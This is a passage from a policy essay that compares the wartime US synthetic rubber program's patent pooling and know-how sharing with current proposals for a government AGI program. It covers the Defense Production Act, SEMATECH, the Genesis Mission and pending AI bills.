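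SEMATECH was a peacetime arrangement with a narrower purpose. By the mid-1980s Japanese companies had taken a dominant share of semiconductor manufacturing, and in 1987 a Pentagon advisory board warned that American weapons depended on foreign chips. The Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition* describes the response. Fourteen American chip companies formed SEMATECH, a consortium whose annual budget of $200 million they split evenly with the Defense Department. The companies set the research agenda. The consortium could not sell chips, so its members kept competing for customers. In 1994 its board voted to stop taking federal money after fiscal year 1996.

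The essay gives SEMATECH too much credit for the American chip industry's recovery in the early 1990s. A 1986 trade agreement with Japan and American companies' shift from memory chips to microprocessors must also have helped. But SEMATECH did show that rivals will share research when the subject is far enough from what they sell.

The essay draws on this history to propose a "National AGI Consortium". Congress would charter it, and companies would hold a majority on its board. The government would release federal money as the consortium met milestones, and members would match that money. The consortium would speed up permits and grid connections for data centers and pay for research that no company has enough reason to do alone, such as common tests and methods for seeing what happens inside a model. It could not develop its own AGI products, and Congress would have to renew it every five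 years.

Giving industry a majority makes it easier to attract companies, but also easier for them to steer the money toward themselves. The essay relies on independent audits, competitive contracts and Pentagon oversight to contain this danger. A larger problem is that each company would keep its own models, so the consortium would do little about Aschenbrenner's fears of stolen weights and of executives with too much power. It would suit a government that mainly needs more electricity and shared research, but not one that thinks the companies are building a weapon.

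### Allies, and the danger of provoking rivals

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes bringing allies into a partnership with AI companies, modeled on the F-35 fighter program. The United States leads that program, and Lockheed Martin is the main contractor. Allied countries join in one of three tiers, and those that pay more get more technology, more chances to bid for work and earlier delivery. CERN, the European physics laboratory, is a more popular comparison, but the paper rejects it because AI has far more military value than particle physics and because the risk of theft would rule out a joint project with China. The paper acknowledges that the F-35 is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

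The paper ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities, based on one researcher's judgment. The allied project comes first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, resistance to misuse and avoiding a race. The national project comes first only on security, and private companies come first only on feasibility, where the allied project is last. The national project comes last on peacefulness because other countries may fear that the United States will use advanced AI against them, and may respond by racing or by threatening conflict.

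In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang base their case on that fear. They argue that if the United States tried to build something that could overpower China, China would try to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or even by striking its data centers. Chessen and Martell likewise warn that a Manhattan Project could start the militarized race that Americans want to avoid. Aschenbrenner accepts much of the danger and discusses defending data centers against outright attack, but he expects China to race and steal in any case.

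If China fears an American monopoly on superintelligence, it will also fear one that grew out of a rubber-style program, although separate companies selling to the public might look less threatening than a sealed military site. The rubber program offers no evidence either way, because Japan had already attacked and the program replaced rubber supplies the United States had lost, without threatening anyone with a new weapon.

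Under a strategy from RAND, the government would not yet commit to any single project. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, RAND's researchers think the path to superintelligence is too uncertain for the government to know the best course. They would have it spend money now to keep options open: on safety research, on ways to track computing power and verify international agreements, and on emergency plans. This is sensible if the government has time, but it would be a poor substitute for a program if officials needed working institutions within months, as they did in early 1942.

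### What the Genesis Mission does

The United States already has a national AI project of a sort. On November 24, 2025, President Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy runs the mission, which aims to double the productivity and impact of American science within a decade by giving researchers AI tools, government supercomputers and the national laboratories' large datasets.

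By its first anniversary, the mission had 297 research projects at 369 institutions, according to the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026). One project will simulate up to a billion situations on the electric grid in a day. Another will apply AI to the design, licensing and operation of nuclear plants. The department had also started running a new supercomputer, Lux, at Oak Ridge. A consortium that supports the work grew from about 40 organizations in July 2026 to about 70 in November.

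Funding is the Genesis Mission's weak point. "We are limited by funding," its director, Darío Gil, said in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). Both houses of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would allow about $467.8 million for Genesis work in fiscal year 2027, but Congress has not passed it. A stopgap law holds spending at the previous year's level until December 11. New grants have continued, including $159 million reported in October in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026). *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) says Gil has also denied reports that his office is taking money from other research to pay for the mission.

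In 1942, Jones did not need a new appropriation for each rubber plant, whereas Gil has to persuade appropriators every year. Federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies and other partners have contributed $2.5 billion worth of computing power, access to models and similar help. Because the government depends on gifts from the companies, it is in no position to tell them what to build.

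Genesis uses AI to advance science and leaves frontier AI companies to develop their own models. The *Hamiltonian Journal* essay criticizes it as a platform for government laboratories with no means of coordinating industry. The consortium has since partly addressed that criticism, but sharing access to a model is much easier than sharing the methods for making one. In *America's Genesis Mission*, Li (2025), writing from a research institute in Beijing, expected trouble over this kind of sharing because companies, universities and laboratories would have to pool valuable data and intellectual property. He also rejects the comparison with the Manhattan Project because it concentrated on one engineering breakthrough, whereas AI advances through constant changes in data, algorithms and computing power that no country can monopolize. Li has an obvious interest in discouraging an American monopoly,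 but his description of Genesis is fair.

### Where the proposals part

Much of the disagreement is about what the companies would accept. Aschenbrenner predicts that they will merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), and Ackerman would not seek their consent. The consortium's supporters think matching funds and faster permits would be enough to persuade them. The rubber companies joined during an emergency and on generous terms, and how well their example applies to AI firms depends partly on which of the two persuaded them.

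Companies that joined would have to decide how much to tell one another. A merged laboratory would share everything with everyone who had clearance, while a consortium on the SEMATECH model would let companies keep their most valuable methods private. The proposals also differ on who should make technical decisions: a government chain of command, an expert board that can forbid a training run, or the companies themselves. In the rubber program the companies had a large say in these decisions, partly because Rubber Reserve had few engineers of its own.

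Supporters of a crash program assume that the state can get results sooner. The rubber program is a hard test of that assumption because the government wasted much of 1941 but built a great deal afterwards. OSRD and Warp Speed both paid for several approaches at once, which also raises the question of whether rivals keep inventing after they agree to share a recipe.

The proposals also imply different endings for the government's role. Aschenbrenner would keep the military uses of superintelligence in government hands and let companies pursue the civilian ones. SEMATECH voluntarily gave up its federal money, and Congress could let the AGI consortium lapse after five years. Hastings-Woodhouse wants leaders to plan for the end before the project starts. The federal government did not do that with rubber, and was still running the industry ten years after the war.

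## Why the companies took part, and what would bring AI companies in

The rubber companies wanted public money well before the United States entered the war, because none of them could sell general-purpose synthetic rubber at a profit. They did not share their patents until December 1941, twelve days after Pearl Harbor, when the Justice Department was pressing them to do so. Generous government funding got the plants started, but it took the war and some legal pressure to get the companies to share their patents.

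### How an oil company came to control Buna rubber

Standard Oil of New Jersey neither made nor used rubber. It wanted a better way to make gasoline, and it looked to Germany for one. By the mid-1920s the chemists of what became I.G. Farben could turn low-grade coal into gasoline, and Standard thought the same chemistry would get more gasoline out of crude oil. The process would also protect Standard if new oil discoveries fell behind demand. Under agreements of 1927 and 1929, Standard gave I.G. 546,011 of its own shares and received control of the process outside Germany. The two companies also promised that I.G. would stay out of the oil business and Standard out of chemicals, except that I.G. could make oil products from coal in Germany.

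Making chemicals from oil fell within both Standard's and I.G.'s businesses, so they set up a joint venture, Jasco, to test and license processes for doing it. The company that originated a process took a five-eighths share in it, and the other took three-eighths. The arrangement did not at first cover Buna rubber, because I.G. made its butadiene from coal and limestone. In the 1930s I.G. developed ways to make butadiene from oil and oil gas, which, Solo explains, gave Standard a minority share in synthetic rubber.

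In September 1939, after Germany invaded Poland, the two companies dissolved their partnership. I.G. assigned the jointly held patents to Standard for the United States and the British and French empires, and kept the rights for the rest of the world. This gave Standard control of the main American patents on a product that had almost no American buyers.

### A rubber company with 51 percent for Standard

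Standard had been trying to create a market for its synthetic rubber since 1938. German experts came over with test results and finished tires, and Standard argued that tougher treads would justify the higher price. It had reason to hurry, since a new invention could quickly make its patents much less valuable.

In the fall of 1939 Standard's executives went to the Army and Navy Munitions Board with a plan for a jointly owned rubber company. They asked for a subsidy or a guaranteed market, but the board could offer neither. They also wanted a letter endorsing the plan, which might help if anyone challenged it in court, and the board was happy to send one.

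Standard proposed the full plan in January 1940. It would hold 51 percent of the common stock and offer the rest to tire companies. It might sell part of its share to other oil or chemical companies, but it would never let the tire companies take control. Standard suspected that the tire companies valued synthetic rubber mainly as a threat to hold down the price of natural rubber, and might lose interest once the threat had worked. Owning some of the stock would at least give them a reason to find uses for the product.

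Three months later Standard dropped the plan, for the stated reason that it could not survive an antitrust attack. Solo writes "ostensibly", which allows for other motives, and the tire companies probably disliked the idea of paying into a business that an oil company controlled. But the legal fear was reasonable. Thurman Arnold, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, was unlikely to approve of a company that combined the basic patents with most of the likely customers. Standard next proposed that all the patent holders license one another and share the royalties, with the largest part going to Standard. It set this proposal aside too when a government program began to look likely.

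Solo thinks the joint company was the only real chance for a general-purpose synthetic rubber industry to be developed privately. He also points out that the wartime industry turned out rather like it, as a sort of producers' cooperative that the government sponsored and financed. Antitrust law had blocked a private monopoly, which made public ownership more likely.

### What the companies wanted from the government

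The tire companies had their own reasons to take part. Cheap natural rubber suited them, but they could not make tires without some kind of rubber. In June 1940 John Collyer of Goodrich told a Senate committee that the country should immediately start making 100 tons of synthetic rubber a day. Once the government offered funding, if a tire company had stayed out, its rivals would also have learned to make synthetic rubber at public expense without it.

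The companies were willing to take part on less generous terms than they eventually got. They sent in proposals under Jones's first scheme, which would have made them pay part of the construction cost. This suggests that the promise of a buyer mattered more to them than a free plant. Without that promise, a company that built a plant could have lost its whole investment as soon as the price of natural rubber fell.

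According to Solo, a skeptical official could see this request for help as a scheme to make the government bear the whole risk of a new industry, whose profits and control would then pass to a few large companies.

The patent dispute continued despite public funding. Firestone and U.S. Rubber had taken licenses from Standard for Buna S. Goodyear and Goodrich had developed their own rubbers, Chemigum and Ameripol, which Standard regarded as modifications of Buna N, its oil-resistant rubber. Even during the emergency of 1941, Standard formally notified Goodyear and Goodrich that they were infringing its patents. It could threaten to sue them while offering them Buna S licenses, and all four tire companies eventually adopted Buna S.

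### Arnold's case and the December pool

On December 19, 1941, the American owners of synthetic rubber patents, including Standard, pooled them in the Rubber Reserve Company, a government agency. Time gave most of the credit to "nudges from the Department of Justice". The Attorney General also cleared the rivals to share patents this way, although the department had frightened Standard out of its own plan in 1940.

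Standard settled the government's antitrust case on March 25, 1942, through a consent decree, a settlement that a court makes binding without a trial. The defendants paid modest fines, and Standard agreed to open its synthetic rubber patents to other companies. The government also began seizing patents in which German companies still had an interest. Its Alien Property Custodian took over enemy assets, including patents that I.G. had assigned to Standard in 1939.

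That same month Arnold testified before Senator Harry Truman's committee on war production. He blamed the rubber shortage on the cartel between Standard and I.G., and said Standard had kept information about butyl rubber from the military to protect its own profits. Standard's executives denied both charges. Solo does not take a side, and his evidence is mixed. One of I.G.'s directors wanted to sell the Buna rights to the international natural rubber cartel, which would probably have suppressed the technology, and Frank Howard of Standard immediately opposed the idea. On the other hand, Standard had acquired an I.G. process that could make butadiene from alcohol, and apparently never tested it properly. It offered the process to the government only in May 1942, royalty-free for the duration of the war, at the height of the dispute over farm alcohol.

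The decree and the seizures came three months after the pool, so they cannot explain why the companies joined it, though they made it much harder for Standard to back out. Arnold's hostility had been plain since at least 1940 and probably influenced the decision in December. But Pearl Harbor had just cut the companies off from much of their future rubber supply, and nobody can say how far the Justice Department would have got without the attack.

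The rubber companies pooled their patents with only the Attorney General's assurance to protect them from antitrust action. That assurance mattered a good deal, but an Attorney General can promise only that the government will not prosecute, and a private competitor may still sue. Congress passed a general wartime exemption six months later, in Section 12 of the Small Business Mobilization Act of June 11, 1942. It allowed the chairman of the War Production Board, after consulting the Attorney General, to certify that an act he had requested or approved in writing served the war effort. Once he had certified an act, nobody could bring an antitrust case over it.

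### Why money would buy less from an AI company

Anthropic's securities filing of November 2, 2026 shows how little a frontier AI company resembles a rubber company of 1940. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), the company had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. It had also committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

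The Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion for all its work under the Defense Production Act in fiscal year 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). That is about a thirtieth of what one AI company has promised to spend. If the government offered to build Anthropic a data center, it would be offering something the company already knows how to finance.

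The filing also shows where public money might still matter. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, after a profit in the previous one, and mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts. If the government asked the company to hold back a new model for six months, the company would still owe its computing bills but would lose the revenue from the model. The government could take over some of that risk, which the company cannot easily carry alone, by promising to cover the bills or to buy the idle computing time for safety research. The RFC did something similar when it promised to buy rubber, but it was paying companies to produce more. Congress might find it much harder to defend paying a rich company to sell less.

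### What else Washington could offer or withhold

The government has limited influence as a customer. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, a move that could seriously complicate intelligence analysis and defense work, according to a New York Times report reposted by Currier (2026). Anthropic's revenue kept rising steeply, although losing federal business may still have cost the company something.

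Electricity and land are more promising. The companies need sites, grid connections and permits for very large data centers, and they can't always get these sooner by paying more. In April 2026 President Trump made five findings under the Defense Production Act that allow the Energy Department to support grid equipment, large energy projects and fuel supplies. The law firm Pillsbury lists grants, loans and purchase commitments among the tools. The government can also lease federal land. To use this help as an inducement, the government would have to reserve it for companies that joined a program, because no company would need to join for a faster permit if every data center got one.

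Chip controls have the same weakness. Restrictions on selling advanced chips to China protect every American AI company, including any that refuses to cooperate. Some chips also reach China despite the restrictions. In the first week of December members of Congress questioned Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, about chips diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Huang said he had not known about it. A government could gain more influence by controlling the order in which American companies receive their chips, as the "DX" rating that the USCC proposed would allow. Even a few months' priority would be valuable to a company in a close race.

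Help with security may appeal to companies that fear foreign spies, since the government has intelligence about attackers that no company can buy. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, part of the legal basis for exchanging such information, protects companies that tell the government about cyber threats. But Congress has extended it only until December 11, according to ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*.

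The companies are asking for antitrust protection. Senators tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defense bill (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026). In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether rivals who agree to slow the release of new capabilities for safety need special protection, or whether existing law can already distinguish a genuine safety agreement from a cartel. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request a ruse.

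Hanley and Rao's suspicion would have been familiar in 1940, when Standard also wanted official approval for an arrangement that served both the national interest and its own position. An agreement among AI companies to slow down could be riskier for competition than the rubber pool was, because the rubber companies combined their patents to produce more rubber, while antitrust law exists largely to stop competitors from agreeing to produce less. A slowdown could also protect today's leaders from smaller companies that were catching up. But refusing all such agreements would leave each company to decide alone whether to wait, which is the problem a safety agreement is supposed to solve. The sensible course is to allow narrow agreements that officials supervise, and American law already has a procedure for that.

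### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, and has renewed it many times since. Three of its parts are in force.

Title I lets the President require companies to accept federal contracts and fill them ahead of other work. According to the Congressional Research Service, the President must also find that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise get it without causing real hardship in the civilian market. Steel fits this description better than an AI model does, because a company can copy a model at almost no cost, but computing time would fit it fairly well.

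Title III covers loans, purchases and promises to purchase, similar to what the RFC offered in 1941 but in much smaller amounts. Purchases and subsidies of more than $50 million to fix a single industrial shortfall normally need an act of Congress, while Jones could commit far more on his own authority.

Title VII lets the government set up voluntary agreements with industry. It also lets the government keep a reserve of industry executives it can call into service, which might have helped Rubber Reserve with its shortage of engineers.

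In February 2026, the government threatened to use the Act against Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon gave it an ultimatum. Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* points to the Title I power over contracts. That power suits a dispute about whose order a factory fills first, but Anthropic was already supplying the government and objected only to certain uses. It is much less clear that officials could use Title I to rewrite a product's terms of use. Within days, President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's technology.

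Even if compulsion is legal, it is a poor way to get the kind of cooperation the rubber program needed. Officials can order a company to deliver a model, but they would struggle to tell whether the company's best engineers were holding back useful advice.

Most of the Act expires on December 11, 2026. Congress extended the deadline from September 30 in a stopgap funding law (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). Another stopgap, lasting until February or March, is the most likely outcome, according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026). In April, a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would renew the Act until 2031. It would also limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies, so a President would have to declare an emergency before using it on AI companies.

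Section 708, which governs voluntary agreements, is one of the few provisions exempt from the Act's expiry date. Even if Congress let the rest of the Act lapse, the government could still use Section 708 to bring rival companies together.

### How a section 708 agreement works

Suppose officials wanted the leading AI companies to exchange methods for detecting deception by their models. Under section 708 they would proceed as follows.

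1. The President finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense or to the programs that prepare for it. He can delegate the rest of the work to an official whom the Senate has confirmed.
2. That official consults the Attorney General and the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and obtains the Attorney General's approval before talking to the companies.
3. The agency issues rules for the process and announces its meetings. A federal official chairs them and keeps a full record, and the antitrust agencies can monitor what the companies do.
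4. Once the companies have a draft, the official certifies that the agreement is necessary. The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC chair, must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the same purpose. The agreement then lasts for up to five years, and officials can renew it.
5. If somebody later brings an antitrust case, a company can defend itself by showing that it acted within the agreement and followed the rules. It loses this defense if it acted for the purpose of violating antitrust law.

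Section 708 offers weaker protection than the statute Congress passed in June 1942. The wartime statute prevented a case from starting, while section 708 gives a company a defense to raise after it has been sued. Section 708 is still considerably stronger than the assurance the rubber companies accepted.

Under the long-standing Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement, American merchant ship owners commit vessels that the Pentagon can call on in an emergency. In return, they get priority for military cargo in peacetime, according to Defense One's *Defense Business Brief* (2026). The cargo attracts the ship owners, and the legal protection makes it safe for them to plan together. An AI agreement would need a comparable incentive, perhaps early access to chips or electricity.

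The government has recently begun using section 708 for other industries. The Department of Energy is setting up a consortium of nuclear fuel companies, following a May 2025 order to seek voluntary agreements. In June 2026 President Trump made the required finding for munitions, citing limited production capacity and fragile supply chains, and delegated the work to the Secretary of War (Federal Register, 2026). That month a Pentagon official told an audience that the companies would cooperate "in a way that would normally be problematic" (The Washington Times, 2026).

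The munitions effort also shows how slow the procedure can be. The Pentagon official in charge told the same audience that he had begun work on a voluntary agreement the previous September, so about nine months passed before the President made the first formal finding. AI companies can release more than one generation of models in that time, so officials who expect to need an agreement in an emergency would do well to prepare it beforehand.

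It is also somewhat unclear what an AI agreement could cover. The existing examples all involve increasing production or making supplies easier to get. A plan to share safety tests or defend data centers fits that pattern reasonably well. But for an agreement to delay training, the Attorney General would have to find that national defense requires American companies to do less, while many officials believe it requires them to stay ahead of China.

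### What the bills in Congress would add

Three proposals now before Congress would give the government a different kind of influence over AI companies. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The FRONTIER Act makes the fewest demands. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the original version in July, with Lori Trahan among its first cosponsors. That version would have required independent audits and incident reports from the largest developers, under national standards meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's revised version sets no binding federal safety standards and leaves stronger state laws in place.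 It therefore removes the freedom from conflicting state laws that the companies wanted, which a government could have offered in exchange for cooperation at no cost to the Treasury.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get a license before releasing an advanced model, with independent organizations doing the testing. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect make permanent the Trump administration's present practice, which has already given the companies some experience of waiting for approval. A license gives the regulator influence every time a company has a new model to sell, whereas a grant gives it much less influence once the company has the money.

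The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would go furthest. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before anyone used them, even internally. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, could also limit how fast capabilities grow, or how much computing power and other inputs companies put into new models. These limits would address the race more directly than a voluntary agreement could, because each company would know that its rivals faced the same ones.

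Maloy is the only Republican behind the SAFE AI Act. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. The companies are also lobbying for milder rules. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill, which Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today.

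All three bills deal mainly with each company's relationship with the government. They would give companies a strong reason to cooperate with a regulator, but a government that also wanted rivals to exchange their methods would probably still need section 708 or a new exemption. In 1941 the Justice Department both pressured the companies to cooperate and gave them permission to do so. Today the pressure would come from a Commerce Department regulator that does not yet exist, and the Attorney General would have to be persuaded separately to give permission.

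## How patents and know-how were shared

The patent pool of December 19, 1941 covered only GR-S, a much narrower scope than Time suggested. Rubber Reserve and the companies settled butadiene, styrene, butyl and tire recipes separately, mostly by early July 1942, and Solo lists eleven agreements or groups of agreements in all. These handled patents fairly well, but know-how was harder to share because a company can license a patent without explaining how to make the invention work.

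### The choices the government turned down

Any chemist can read a patent, which is public, but nobody may use the invention without the owner's permission. The new government plants would use many inventions that belonged to companies, so the patent owners could have claimed a share of the value of every pound of rubber. Many operators would also have to run processes that others had developed, and in early 1942 nobody knew which inventions the plants would need.

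The government could have seized the patents it wanted and left the owners to sue for compensation. Solo thinks the companies would have fought hard against this. The patents might also have been less useful than expected. When the Alien Property Custodian seized I.G. Farben's patents, he got the legal rights but not the German engineers, and Solo wonders how much a patent is worth without the know-how.

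Another option was to pool the patents immediately and have an arbitrator set the royalties later, when experience had shown what each invention was worth. This would probably have been the fairest way to pay inventors, but the proposal failed because neither the patent owners nor the government would have known in advance how much the royalties would be.

Rubber Reserve chose a simpler course. In most cases where it paid for patents, it offered a flat royalty that covered existing inventions and any later ones the companies built into the plants. The companies divided the money and arranged the exchange of technical information themselves, and the government occasionally mediated. This arrangement capped the Treasury's bill and let a company take over an unfamiliar process without first bargaining with every patent holder, a considerable advantage in 1942. Solo complains that nobody ever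 explained how the parties had decided that the royalties were reasonable.

A company that wanted Rubber Reserve to reimburse its research costs had to give the agency free use of any resulting inventions in synthetic rubber, and universities accepted similar terms.

### The main agreements

| Subject | Date | Main parties besides Rubber Reserve | Wartime royalty | How know-how traveled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
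| GR-S | December 1941 | Standard Oil and the Big Four; others joined later | None | A committee of the five companies |
| Butadiene | February 1942 | Oil and chemical companies | One-eighth of a cent a pound | Mostly through the technical adviser |
| Styrene | March 1942 | Oil and chemical companies | One-eighth of a cent a pound | Through the technical adviser |
| Butyl | May 1942 | Standard Oil | None | From Standard, for reasonable payment |
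| Tire compounding | July 1942 | The Big Four | None | A committee of the four companies |

The GR-S terms were the simplest. Each company opened its patents on general-purpose rubber to the program and got free use of the others' patents in return. One dispute remained, because Standard never accepted that the government had the right to seize the Buna S patents. In 1943 Standard gave Rubber Reserve a free license for the life of those patents. Rubber Reserve could then grant permanent free licenses to any company that cooperated in the war program and offered its own patents on the same terms.

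Butadiene was more complicated because several oil companies had competing processes. A general agreement set the royalty and required the companies to license newcomers on terms no worse than they gave anyone else. (Solo's text dates this agreement to September 1942, but a 1950 White House report that he quotes gives February 5, which fits the other dates better.) Standard, Shell, Phillips Petroleum and Universal Oil Products (a developer of refining processes) also made a supplementary agreement on their main methods of stripping hydrogen from oil gases. These four licensed one another for free. A newcomer owed one-eighth of a cent a pound on butadiene made for the government, and three-eighths of a cent on butadiene it used itself or sold elsewhere.

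Styrene followed the same pattern, with a royalty of 5 percent of the sale price on styrene sold to other customers. Butyl remained Standard's product. The government used the butyl patents for free during the war, but afterwards licensees would owe 5 percent of net sales, falling to 4 percent once total output passed 100,000 tons and to 3 percent above 200,000. Separate agreements covered Du Pont's neoprene and the Thiokol Corporation's rubber substitute, and a few others covered particular patents.

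If companies could not agree on how to divide the butadiene or styrene royalty, they could take the dispute to the technical adviser and then to an arbitrator. A senior federal judge would choose the arbitrator if the companies could not. The companies never used this procedure. The four oil companies split most of the butadiene money among themselves. The styrene companies had more trouble agreeing, and Standard went to court to make Dow and Monsanto settle. Congress ended the GR-S agreement in 1946, while the butadiene and butyl agreements lasted until 1952.

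### How a better process could cost its user money

According to Solo, the butadiene and styrene royalties had the side effect of rewarding companies for using only their own patented processes. Rubber Reserve paid the royalty to whichever company ran the plant, and that company kept the whole payment unless it used a rival's process, in which case it owed the rival a share. The government reimbursed its production costs in either case.

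Take an invented plant that makes 100 million pounds of butadiene a year, or 50,000 short tons. At one-eighth of a cent a pound, its operator receives $125,000 in royalties and keeps all of it. A rival then offers a patented process that would cut production costs by a quarter of a cent a pound. If the operator adopts it for half the plant's output, the results for the year are:

- Production costs fall by 50 million × $0.0025 = $125,000. The government gets the whole saving, because it pays the costs.
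- The operator may owe the rival half of its royalties, which is 50 million × $0.00125 = $62,500.
- The operator's fee for running the plant does not change.

The operator has saved the government $125,000 and lost $62,500 by doing so. It would have done better to leave the rival's process alone.

This is Solo's reading of the contracts, and it probably overstates the effect during the war. The four oil companies with the main processes had licensed one another for free, and nobody ever took a claim to arbitration. Wartime butadiene production peaked in 1945 at 575,482 short tons. Even if the government had paid the royalty on every pound, it would have come to about $1.4 million, less than the whole program cost to run for one day. Still, operators on a fixed fee already had little incentive to change a process, and the royalty rule slightly weakened it.

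Rubber Reserve could have removed the penalty fairly cheaply by letting the operator keep its royalty and paying the inventor separately. In the example, the government would have paid the rival $62,500 and still been $62,500 better off. An AI program that paid companies for sharing their methods would face the same choice. A company that lost part of its own payment whenever it adopted a rival's safety technique would have a reason to prefer its own, even if the rival's worked better.

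### Committees for insiders, an adviser for everyone else

A license allowed a company to use a process, but its engineers still had to learn how to run it. For GR-S and tire compounding, the large companies set up technical committees and exchanged information directly. Solo, who finds fault with most of the program, concedes that this worked well enough as long as only the large companies were involved. Specialists who ran similar plants could ask one another questions, and each company expected information in return.

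For butadiene and styrene, the companies mostly relied on Edward Weidlein, a chemist who ran the Mellon Institute, an industrial research center in Pittsburgh, and worked part-time as Rubber Reserve's technical consultant. The companies submitted technical information to him, and he could pass it to another company if he thought this necessary or desirable. He was also supposed to mediate royalty disputes, but his consulting work left him little time for any of this.

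Even a full-time adviser would have struggled with the rules. A company had to request particular information and justify each request. If a refinery's catalyst kept failing, its engineers had to know that, say, Shell had run a relevant test, and then explain to Weidlein why they needed the results. They could not search through everything other companies had learned about catalysts. Engineers at the companies that had developed the process might well have heard of such a test, but newcomers to the industry probably had not.

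Solo thinks this defeated the purpose of a pool, since nobody was looking for knowledge that would help other plants. *Technical Reports and Standards*, which describes Solo as a severe critic, notes that Rubber Reserve's own reports praised the cooperation between industry and government. The two views can be reconciled, because Rubber Reserve dealt mainly with the large companies, which had reason to be satisfied, while much of Solo's evidence comes from people who were trying to get information out of those companies.

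The Soviet Union, one of the outsiders, had been making synthetic rubber for more than ten years, and in February 1942 it offered to exchange engineers and information. According to the Justice Department, Weidlein refused because the American program was already fixed. He later explained that people in the industry were dubious and that an exchange might have made it harder to get the companies to cooperate. Jesse Jones recalled only a plan for each country to send the other fifty tires, and he thought the ships carrying them had been sunk. Conant and colleagues found the handling of the offer inexplicable. They thought that if the government had accepted it, plants using the Russian process might have been well on the way to completion by September.

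That is a generous guess, given how long the American plants took. Weidlein's worry was also reasonable, since companies that share reluctantly with one another may share even less if a foreign government will see the results. But he was deciding for the country whether to accept an ally's technical help, and he had no staff who could assess what the Russians knew. An American mission went to Russia in December 1942, when the chance of a useful exchange had largely passed. Rubber Reserve reported that the trip contributed nothing material to its program.

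### Six weeks to release the tire recipes

The worst quarrel over know-how was about compounding, the step in which a manufacturer mixes raw rubber with carbon black and other ingredients before shaping it into a product. Manufacturers kept most of their recipes secret, and those for natural rubber had to be changed for GR-S. The recipes mattered a great deal in 1942 because heavy tires still needed some natural rubber, and a better recipe could make the stockpile last longer.

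On June 12, the War Production Board's Rubber Branch called together specialists from several companies to plan a training program for the whole industry. On July 3, the Big Four signed their compounding agreement with Rubber Reserve. The agreement let them share recipes with one another but forbade them to pass on what they learned from the committee. Only Rubber Reserve could release that information to another manufacturer, and only if the manufacturer needed it to make a product from government rubber and handed over everything it knew about the same product.

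A Dr. Rogers from the Rubber Branch told the Rubber Survey Committee about his office's attempt to get the recipes. At his request, Rubber Reserve's president, Klossner, wrote to the Big Four that they were free to disclose whatever they owned independently, but U.S. Rubber still refused. Its staff said that nobody could separate what the company owned alone from what it had learned through the committee, and that there was no procedure for getting information back from those who received it.

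The Rubber Branch then asked Rubber Reserve to transfer the whole contract to the War Production Board, and Klossner agreed. Rogers and two colleagues met the companies' patent lawyers at ten in the morning and proposed to admit every tire maker. The lawyers objected. Shortly before six, the officials dropped that proposal and asked only for the transfer. At about 7:30, Stanley Crossland of Rubber Reserve told them he could not transfer the contract after all.

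Rogers's office next offered to supply experimental GR-S to companies that agreed to disclose what they were doing and report what they found. After consulting Goodyear and Goodrich, Firestone replied that the companies would release general material but nothing specific to tires and inner tubes, the information other tire makers needed most.

Rubber Reserve had some defense for the secrecy terms. Its lawyer said they were meant to protect the companies under patent law, which restricted the disclosure of secret inventions. Crossland had also offered the War Production Board two seats on the committee if its representatives would keep the secrets too. Rogers declined because he would have been unable to use the information, and he guessed that 99 percent of it had nothing to do with patents.

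Conant and his colleagues reported on September 10 that the recipes had reached the rest of the industry only in the previous few days, after six weeks of repeated effort. They wanted the companies to share information fully while competing as much as possible in research and operation. But the companies had agreed to exchange recipes only with rivals that had recipes of their own to offer, and they saw little reason to help smaller companies that would still be competing with them after the war.

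### What AI companies could put into a pool

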